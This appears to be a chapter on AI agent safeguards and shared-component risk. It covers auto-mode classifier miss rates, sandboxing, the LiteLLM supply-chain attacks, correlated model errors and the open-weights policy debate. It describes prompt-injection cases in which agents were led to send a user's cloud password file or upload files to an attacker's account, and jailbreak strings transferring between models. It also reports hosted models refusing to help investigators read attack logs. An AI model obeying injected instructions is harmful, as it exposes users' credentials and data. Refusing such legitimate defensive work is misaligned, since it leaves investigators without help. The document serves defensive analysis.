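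Vague instructions are much harder for auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which an earlier Claude model did routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code and cancelling jobs. The researchers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. It let so many bad actions through partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed about 70% of the bad actions it did review.

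BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports much lower rates from Anthropic's own early tests. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, a rough estimate because it represents only about nine actions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary requests. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the user's project. The tests all measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that auto mode is good at recognising obviously dangerous commands and much worse at judging how much a vague request was meant to allow. Asking a tired user to approve each step may not solve that problem either.

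Other companies can add checks around the same tools. Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer* (2026) describes Sage, a free program from the security company Gen that intercepts commands, web requests and file changes in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. Sage compares them with lists of known threats and checks whether a software package the agent is about to install exists and how old it is. Gen's researchers found malicious instructions in nearly 15% of the OpenClaw "skills" (shared add-ons) they observed. But users have to install Sage themselves, and those who install unfamiliar skills without checking them are probably the least likely to install it.

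### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can use, whatever the program tries to do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs both restrictions. An agent with free use of the network can send out the keys to the developer's servers, and one that can change any file can alter the system to escape the sandbox.

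In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files only in the current project and connect only to network addresses that someone has approved. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts. Because the agent can work freely within them, Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts. Most safeguards add overhead, but sandboxing reduces it for many tasks.

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, though, users had to turn it on with a command. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, already ran commands in a sandbox with the network blocked by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that sandboxes also take some upkeep, because each new tool may need its own exceptions. And if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program runs without it unless the user has changed a setting, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial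 guide. This lets people keep working, but a developer who misses the warning may not realize the sandbox is off.

A sandbox can block an attack that a classifier can't detect, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting instructions into Claude Code. The instructions included a request, placed among ordinary setup steps, to read the employee's cloud password file and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the request did come from the user. Blocking the network connection would have stopped the theft. However, if the tool lets users approve new addresses on the spot, a user who has already been tricked may approve the attacker's address too.

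Claude Cowork, a version for office work, relies less on the judgment of users, who may not be able to judge a command. It runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has selected. The user's passwords stay outside it. But a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine, so the company has to collect the machine's records afterwards.

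Even this stronger boundary had a gap. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its list of permitted addresses included them. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file, along with an access key for a different Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now checks which account each request belongs to as well as where it is going.

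Developers building their own agents would face the same problem with any service that accepts uploads. Anthropic has published its sandbox software so that they can use it, and outsiders can also inspect it. Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

Restricting a tool can be simpler than watching how an agent uses it. If the coffee-machine firm connects its assistant to the order database, the assistant needs to look up deliveries but doesn't need to change addresses or issue refunds. An agent framework could make every database connection read-only unless the developer grants more access. Then, even if a customer tricked the assistant into promising a refund, the assistant couldn't issue it.

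## What happens when a shared component or a shared safeguard fails?

An attacker who takes over a shared component can use it against everyone who installs it, and a flaw in a shared safeguard can harm everyone who relies on it. A safeguard can also work as intended but apply a rule that is wrong for some users, who then meet the same refusal in every product that includes it. All three failures happened in 2026. Attackers took over the gateway LiteLLM twice, LiteLLM's own key check turned out to have a flaw, and hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

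### March: the attackers came through a security scanner

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application send requests to more than 100 language models in one standard format. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments Wiz has data on. Gateways are valuable targets because they store access keys.

The attack began with another shared tool, Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for security holes. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to copy the new ones. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP compromised Trivy itself.

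LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of the automated process that tests and publishes each release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses in that process. The process did not specify which version of Trivy to run, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the permanent passwords for publishing releases. Trivy only needed to read LiteLLM's code, but once compromised, it gave the attackers the publishing passwords.

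On 24 March the attackers used those passwords to upload two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. A timeline in CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* (2026) shows 46,996 direct downloads in 46 minutes, which fits LiteLLM's account better.

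Automated build systems may download the same package many times a day, so 47,000 downloads means far fewer than 47,000 victims. A better estimate came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary. A company's presence in the archive doesn't show what the thieves did with its data.

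The users at risk were mostly those who installed or upgraded LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or whose other software did so for them. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs to run) was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. LiteLLM Cloud, the hosted service, was also safe, as was anyone who installed from the source code or stayed on an older version.

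Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, warned others about the malicious version after it caused serious problems on his computer. If the attackers' code had run without noticeable effects, that version might have stayed available for much longer.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It began signing its Docker images and restricted publishing to one account tied to a particular laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

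By October a different mistake had given attackers a way around this. On 27 May, LiteLLM had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform where it ran AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), drawing on LiteLLM's own analysis, reports that an attacker used the key to enter the platform on 10 October and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. Nobody had limited what the token could do, so it gave the attacker control of all the company's code. The attacker then obtained similar tokens from two engineers.

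At the start of the week of 19 October, LiteLLM relaxed its publishing rule to let two engineers send customers fixes every day. Under the new rule, any two engineers could publish a release if one started it and the other approved it. An attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). It was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker copies were available for about two and a half hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) gives Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. Criminals use stolen credentials like these to run models at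 the owner's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Business customers who got LiteLLM through its private registry were unaffected, as was anyone who stayed on an earlier version. The official Docker image had protected its users in March, but this time it exposed those who fetched the bad release or whatever was labelled "latest" or "main-stable".

### Safeguards with their own flaws

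The LiteLLM gateway checks a caller's key before it passes on a request. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, that check had a flaw that exposed the gateway's database to attack, according to LiteLLM (2026). A researcher reported it through the company's reward programme, and version 1.83.7 fixed it. Like the flaws in PyTorch's safe mode, this one shipped in the company's own releases, without anyone compromising the release process.

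Another fault affected only developers who had added a safeguard. If a custom guardrail returned a user's entire request, LiteLLM could copy the user's access keys into its logs in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

Safeguards also attract attackers because of the access people give them. TeamPCP targeted a second company's security tools the day before it uploaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, called the pattern deliberate, because such tools tend to run where valuable credentials are stored. A guard model that reads every message a company's customers send would attract attackers for the same reason.

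### When the rule itself is wrong

After the July 2026 break-in, hosted models refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face's security team, which switched to an open-weight model. No one had attacked the hosted models or found a bug in them.

The logs of an attack contain the attacker's commands, so a request to explain those commands can look much like a request to carry them out. A safeguard that checks only the text can't easily determine who is asking or why. A rule that is right for nearly everyone who pastes in such commands may still be wrong for an investigator, and switching providers won't help much if the new one applies a similar rule.

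A provider could solve much of this by checking identities and giving approved security teams a less restricted model. But a team needs that approval before the emergency, and many small organisations won't think to apply. Tse and colleagues list incident response as a benefit of open-weight models, since defenders can run them on their own infrastructure and depend less on a few closed providers. Running the model locally also keeps logs, which may contain passwords, inside the organisation, though attackers can use the same model.

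The coffee-machine firm could prepare for this fairly cheaply by choosing a fallback model in advance and testing it on old server logs. It would then know how much memory the model needs before anyone breaks into the network.

### Twenty failures a year, or a thousand at once

Sharing a safeguard changes how failures cluster even if it doesn't change how many to expect. Take 1,000 systems, each with a safeguard that has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is

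$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20,$$

whether each system has its own safeguard or all of them share one. If the safeguards are separate and fail independently, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4,$$

so most years bring between 16 and 24 failures. If all 1,000 systems share one safeguard, there is a 98% chance that none fails and a 2% chance that they all do.

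Most real systems fall somewhere in between. If the failures of any two systems have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \times (1 + 999\rho)}.$$

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 4.4 to about 15, so systems that look almost independent in pairs can still produce very bad years.

A shared safeguard may also be better than the ones developers would build themselves. If its yearly chance of failure is 0.5%, the expected number of failures drops to 5 a year, but all 1,000 systems still fail together about once in 200 years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm grows with the number of systems that fail at once.

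| How harm grows | Separate safeguards, 2% | One shared safeguard, 2% | One shared safeguard, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure does 1 unit of harm | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| A single failure does all the harm (1 unit) | Almost 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Harm is the square of the number of failures | 420 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The first row fits harms such as insults and invented refund policies, and here the better shared safeguard is clearly the better choice. The second row is the weakest-link case. With 1,000 separate safeguards, at least one is almost certain to fail each year, so sharing one greatly reduces the risk, provided nobody can remove it. The third row fits harms that get worse when they happen together. If 20 hospitals lose an AI system over a year, their neighbours can help, but if 1,000 lose it on the same morning, there may be no neighbours able to help. For harms like these, the shared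 safeguard's yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.04% to match the separate ones.

Calculations that treat failures as random leave out attackers, who choose their targets. If breaking a safeguard costs $50,000 and each system is worth $100 to a thief, the thief would lose money attacking a system with its own safeguard but would make $50,000 by breaking one that protects 1,000 systems. Sharing also helps the defenders, because 1,000 firms that each contribute $200 can pay for a much better defence than any one of them could alone. The risk is greatest when a component has many users and very few people maintaining it.

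### Do systems built on the same models fail together?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that heavy reliance on the same algorithm, known as "monoculture", can do harm even if nothing breaks. In its model, firms hire from the same applicants and can either rank them with a shared algorithm or make their own, less accurate judgements. Each firm may do best by choosing the algorithm, yet the firms can end up with worse employees overall than if none had used it.

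A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms choose in turn from three applicants, one of whom is excellent. The algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time. If both firms follow it, one of them hires that person 80% of the time. Human recruiters pick the excellent applicant first only 55% of the time. But when the first firm's recruiter misses, the second firm's recruiter takes a fresh look at the two who remain and chooses correctly 65% of the time. The total is

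$$0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.65 \approx 84\%.$$

A second firm that uses the same hiring algorithm as the first repeats part of the first firm's mistake, whereas a second recruiter can correct it. Similarly, a second filter with the same blind spots as the first won't catch what the first missed because of them.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at the people on the receiving end in *Picking on the Same Person*. They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

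$$\frac{P(\text{all systems fail a person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}.$$

If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of good applicants would be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 2%, the ratio of actual to expected rejections is 20. In the researchers' tests, sharing training data reliably made failures fall more heavily on the same people. The results for sharing a base model were mixed and depended a good deal on how developers adapted it, so two products built on Qwen will not necessarily fail on the same questions.

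Using models from different companies may give less protection than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

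Those studies measured wrong answers and unfair decisions, not failing safeguards. Zou, Wang and colleagues tested safeguards more directly in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used open-weight models to find strings of text that overcome refusals, then tried the strings on hosted models they could not inspect. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 in 87.9% of tests and on GPT-4 in 53.6%, but on Claude 2 in only 2.1%. The researchers suspected that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because one of the open-weight models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. All of these models are obsolete, and the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. But the experiment shows that a weakness can spread between companies that share no software, and that it may have little effect on a model trained differently.

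### How quickly a repair reaches everyone

One repair to a shared component can also help everyone who uses it, and this works best with hosted services. When outside researchers reported a way to bypass LiteLLM's login under certain conditions, the company updated all of LiteLLM Cloud before announcing the problem, so its cloud customers didn't have to do anything. People who ran the program themselves had to notice the announcement and upgrade.

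Downloaded weights are much harder to repair. Tse and colleagues point out that a host can give everyone a fix at once, while a fix to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Imagine a flaw in a model that 1,000 products use. If a host repairs it in a day, the total exposure is 1,000 product-days. If the products run on downloaded weights and a tenth of the remaining developers update each week, it is

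$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10{,}000 \text{ product-weeks},$$

or 70 times as much. Even this is optimistic, because some developers never update and fine-tuned versions need to be trained again from the repaired weights.

A channel that can quickly deliver a repair to everyone can also quickly deliver a mistake. Two LiteLLM releases in July 2026 broke the reuse of stored prompts for people who ran Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock. Every request still succeeded, so the only visible sign was a higher bill. Teams that reported the problem were spending two to three times as much as before, and the fix took six days.

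Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can now turn a public fix into an attack before users can upgrade, so it plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws through its private registry first and publish them later. This protects organisations with access to the registry, but everyone else will get the fixes at the same time as attackers.

Repairs also can't undo a theft. PyPI removed both bad releases of LiteLLM within hours, but every stolen password kept working until its owner changed it. The October attack depended on a key that LiteLLM had known about for more than four months.

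### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Developers could have protected themselves from both attacks by pinning, which means telling an installer to use one exact version of a component instead of the newest. But according to CryptoSlate's timeline, 2,337 other packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM in March, and 88% of them allowed the bad versions. A developer who installed one of those packages could get LiteLLM without having heard of it.

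Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to go back to version 1.82.6 or earlier, or wait for a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 contained none of the attackers' code, but it had the faulty key check. A firm that pinned it in March and never updated it would have avoided the October attack but remained open to one that exploited the key check.

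As a compromise, a developer can accept new versions automatically, but only after they have been public for some time. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid both LiteLLM releases. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages that LiteLLM itself uses. A delay works only if someone else examines new versions sooner. McMahon found the March attack because he had installed the bad version, and if everybody had waited a day, the discovery might have come a day later. Security companies can check new packages early, on isolated machines that hold no real passwords.

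After the March attack, McMahon's company, FutureSearch, made a habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. This caution proved expensive when the company deployed a version with a billing fault that the project had fixed three weeks earlier (FutureSearch, 2026). An exception for urgent fixes would help, but developers would need a way to tell whether a release labelled urgent is genuine.

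Developers can reduce their exposure to compromised components by installing fewer of them. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM, which passes requests to Mistral's models, was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without the package.

### Who can publish a release

After March, LiteLLM set out to keep one compromised tool from reaching everything else. It planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so a scanner could no longer read the publishing passwords. It also began replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire shortly after use, which leaves a thief who copies one very little time to use it.

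In October, the release required two people's approval, but one attacker held both people's tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If one break-in exposes both, the chance can be as high as 1%, in which case the second approval adds no protection. The old rule was inconvenient because it tied publishing to one laptop, which an online thief could not simply copy. That rule might have stopped the attack, although someone with control of all the company's code may have found another way.

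Signatures have a similar limit, because they show only which publisher's system produced a file. The attackers uploaded the March versions without going through LiteLLM's release system, so checking for a signature could have exposed them. But the October version had a valid signature because the release system itself had produced it.

Comparing each package with the public source code might have caught both. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) warns about mismatches between the two. The March packages contained code that was not in LiteLLM's repository, and IT-Administrator reports that the official source for 1.107.0 was also clean. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its older releases with their source. A package index could do this for every upload by default, although compiled programs are harder to compare with their source than plain Python files.

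### Updating a few systems first

In a staged update, the maintainer sends a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. If the first stage covers 1% of 1,000 systems, a fault that appears at that stage affects 10 of them. Hosted services can stage updates easily, but a public package index normally gives the newest version to anyone who requests the package.

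The first stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. A crash may show up in minutes, but the July billing problem became obvious only as costs mounted, and a password theft may go unnoticed for weeks. Staging limits the number of victims, but even if a theft is discovered early, the 10 systems in the first stage have already lost their passwords.

Maintainers also have to act on what they learn. In September 2026 a fault in LiteLLM 1.100.0 repeatedly crashed one large customer's gateway by using up its memory. Someone had described the memory growth three days before the stable release, and the team had already merged a fix into the next version, but nobody added it to 1.100.0 in time.

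### Adding a second safeguard of a different kind

Two safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. More generally, if the misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9.$$

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful content, together they miss 1% of it when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, and 10% when the filters are identical. A guard model fine-tuned from the same base model as the assistant it checks may share more of the assistant's errors than its developer expects. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike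 as the models improve.

A second safeguard that works differently from the first is less likely to share its weakness. Text that gets past a guard model won't open a network connection that the operating system has blocked. A clever prompt can't make a model explain virology it never learned, unless the prompt or a search tool supplies the missing facts.

Layering filters also blocks more harmless requests. If two filters each block 1% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 2%. Each extra filter is another that might block an investigator working with attack logs. Blocking a request only when a second check confirms the first alarm avoids some of these errors, but it also lets through any attack that the first filter catches and the second misses, so it suits minor harms better than severe ones.

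The coffee-machine firm could also limit the damage from a failure by giving the gateway its own access keys, each with a monthly spending cap, and storing the keys to the firm's order database and bank account somewhere else. If another bad release got through, the firm would have to replace a few keys and might lose that month's budget, but the thief would not get its customers' addresses.

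## Who sets, pays for and answers for the shared defaults?

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process at its own expense after the March attack, and people who install the free version also benefit. Makers of shared components often pay to build and maintain safeguards and handle the complaints when those safeguards get in someone's way, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Why makers build too few safeguards

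Suppose a serving program has 20,000 users, and its maintainers are thinking of switching on a guard model by default. Building and maintaining it would cost $300,000 a year. After allowing for delays and wrong refusals, it would prevent an average of $100 of harm a year per user, or $2 million in total, mostly to the users' customers and to strangers. The maintainers get back 5% of that through goodwill and paid support. Each year 2% of users complain about a blocked request, and each complaint takes $100 of staff time. The maintainers' own balance is

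$$0.05 \times 2{,}000{,}000 - 300{,}000 - 400 \times 100 = -240{,}000.$$

In this hypothetical example, the guard model is worth $1.66 million a year to everyone combined, but its maintainers lose $240,000 by providing it. Any component whose users pay little or nothing for it will have a similar gap between its total value and what its maintainers earn from it.

Complaints also give maintainers a one-sided view of a default's effects. When PyTorch switched on its safe mode, flair's maintainers noticed because their models stopped loading. But a developer protected from a malicious file by the safe mode may never have known there was an attack.

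The maintainers in this example would break even if they got back 17% of the benefit. A company that sells hosting might recover that much, since some customers choose a host partly because they trust it. Otherwise, 100 companies that depend on the program could pay $3,400 each, although each would be better off if only the others paid. Liability could also change the incentives by making someone pay for the harm that a missing safeguard allows.

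### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The largest attempt to share the work among companies began on 27 July 2026, days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Mint reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies had launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools. Nvidia presented it as a response to the break-in, during which closed models had refused to help the defenders.

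Nvidia also had a political motive. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the company wanted to "get in front of this conversation" about new AI laws in Washington. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) lists Mistral, Hugging Face, Adobe and Dell among the alliance's members, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The Linux Foundation now runs the alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that membership had passed 120 by early August. In October, Weatherford said "hundreds and hundreds" more companies were waiting to be vetted.

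The alliance's main proposal so far is SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Members would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and develop shared controls against them. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents SAFE as a request for comments, so it is not yet a working service. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that the alliance also introduced open tools for securing agents at the August security conference.

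An exchange like this could help makers of shared components. LiteLLM is probably not the only company to have left an exposed key active. If ten companies reported the same mistake, a gateway's maintainers would have a good reason to make keys expire by default. But each company would have to admit an embarrassing failure to an organisation full of its competitors.

At a conference in Prague, an audience member raised this problem with Weatherford and asked whether the alliance was only symbolic. He conceded that companies would always ask whether sharing was in their own interest, and pointed to the number of participants. That number is weak evidence, because joining is easier than contributing. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that the software company had joined, but most of the work the paper described, such as publishing the source code of GitLab's AI gateway,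 was already under way. The number of incidents that members report, and the number of defaults that change as a result, would be better evidence.

### Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire

A smaller partnership, announced in September 2026, has the narrower aim of developing methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models. Its members are Hugging Face, Goodfire and Base Labs, the research lab of the model-hosting company Baseten. They promised to publish the methods, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

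Base Labs' *Our research agenda* gives a commercial reason for the work. Many organisations hesitate to use open models because they don't trust them, and Base Labs wants to reassure them by building a "safety stack". Baseten earns money when companies run open models on its service, so it can recover some of the cost of making those models safer. Investors have given it the money to do that work. Baseten says it has raised more than $2 billion and is worth $13 billion. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

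Base Labs' *A note from the lab* commits the lab to publishing all its results, including negative ones. This matters because researchers have often reported strong results for their own defences that other people's tests did not confirm. If the lab keeps this commitment, its reports of failed defences would also save other developers from trying the same thing.

Goodfire already offers its monitoring tool through Baseten, but a tool tied to one host mainly helps that host's customers. A published training method could also help developers that run their own models, such as the coffee-machine firm. So the partnership's value to other developers depends mostly on methods it has yet to deliver.

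The safety stack also involves choices about values. Base Labs wants to remove censorship and hidden trigger words from open models, and few of its customers would object to that. It also wants to use a written set of principles to train models towards values "more aligned with American open-source". A developer in Bangkok who downloaded such a model would get those values by default, just as one who downloads Qwen today gets whatever values Alibaba trained into it.

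### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face has more influence over shared defaults than either alliance, because it can decide what millions of people find when they look for a model. *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, from Tom's Hardware, gives Nvidia's count of more than 18 million Hugging Face users and 3 million models.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids, among other things, malware, sexual material involving minors, and sexual content made to harass someone or without the consent of the person shown. The company can remove a model, block its downloads, or require users to accept conditions before downloading it. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board notorious for hate speech.

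Hugging Face does not treat a lack of refusals as a violation in itself, and thousands of models stripped of their refusals remain on the site. It removed a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 that was advertised for hacking but left others up, so it seems to have judged the advertised purpose more than what the model could do.

Under this policy, staff can read a description in a minute, and security teams and researchers keep access to models that answer their questions. But an uploader may be able to avoid removal by writing a blander description of the same weights. The policy is therefore fairly effective against models made openly for harassment or fraud, but much less effective against weakest-link harms, where the danger comes from the model's abilities.

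Testing every model instead would be expensive. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. If Hugging Face spent all of that on checking models, it would have about $50 for each of its 3 million models. It could concentrate on the few thousand that account for half of all downloads, but a person looking for a stripped model will be willing to use an obscure one.

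A cheaper step would be for the hub to use its labels to mark stripped models clearly. The hub already records which model many of its models were built from, so it could also mark everything built on a stripped model. The coffee-machine firm would then be less likely to pick one by accident. The mark would not stop someone who wanted a stripped model, and might help them find one.

### What Nvidia's purchase would change

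Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face on 3 September 2026. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance. Nvidia would pay about $11.9 billion to shareholders and set aside up to $1 billion in equity to retain employees.

Hugging Face made the first approach to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company needed more resources and greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. The approach was a change of direction for Delangue, who had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*).

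The safety argument for the purchase is mostly financial. Nvidia says it can help improve the hub's security, reliability and model evaluation. It also profits when people run more models of any kind, because most models run on its chips. It could therefore recover some of the cost of better scanning and testing in a way that an independent hub could not.

The case against Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is that Nvidia would own a hub on which it also competes, having published more than 500 models there. A hub's owner decides which models to recommend, which file formats to support and which warnings to display, and small changes to any of these could favour its own products without breaking an explicit promise. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about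 Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV and based on two unnamed sources. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and may not lead to any action.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in a blog post that the company would keep the hub open to all models, clouds and chips. He then left the job on 12 November and returned on 1 December. Delangue said the changes had not derailed the deal, but a company's policy can depend on who runs it. The public promises also don't settle what Nvidia would do about stripped models, and either a stricter or a looser policy would be compatible with staying "open".

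### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By August, the signatories on Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, as well as Ollama and Unsloth, whose software many developers use to run and fine-tune models.

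The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the maker loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argue that openness lets many more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They want the government to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which would help with the funding problem described above.

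Hugging Face's experience in July supports the point about defenders. The claim about safeguards is only partly right. Finding out why Olmo lost its refusals required published training data and checkpoints, and most makers of open-weight models release neither. Outsiders can study released weights, but so far they have become much better at removing safeguards than at making them last.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It also wants tighter controls on chip sales to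 China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on large amounts of a rival's output.

Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. This is a good objection because the evidence from cybersecurity, where a programmer can fix a security hole in a day once a model has found it, doesn't carry over to biology.

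Neither side wants to ban open weights as a category, so they are closer than the public argument suggests. They may still disagree about particular models. If testers judge an open-weight model as though its safeguards had already been removed, a very capable one could fail where a closed model with the same abilities passes. A mandatory test would then block that release even without a ban on open weights. Whether that is a flaw in the test or its purpose depends on how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, which is why Amodei wants to measure the danger first.

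Both sides also have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or tools for open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticises Anthropic's complaint about distillation, because AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argues that Anthropic's concern about China is a matter of US policy rather than safety, since Anthropic supplies the US government and defence sector. These criticisms don't affect the case for testing, which would apply to American models too.

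Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* argues instead that communities rather than a few firms should set safety rules. People who use a model know things its maker doesn't. French speakers, for example, could have caught the Azure filter's mistake over the formal word for "you". Public rules also let outsiders find mistakes, such as the missing category for violence in Stable Diffusion's image checker.

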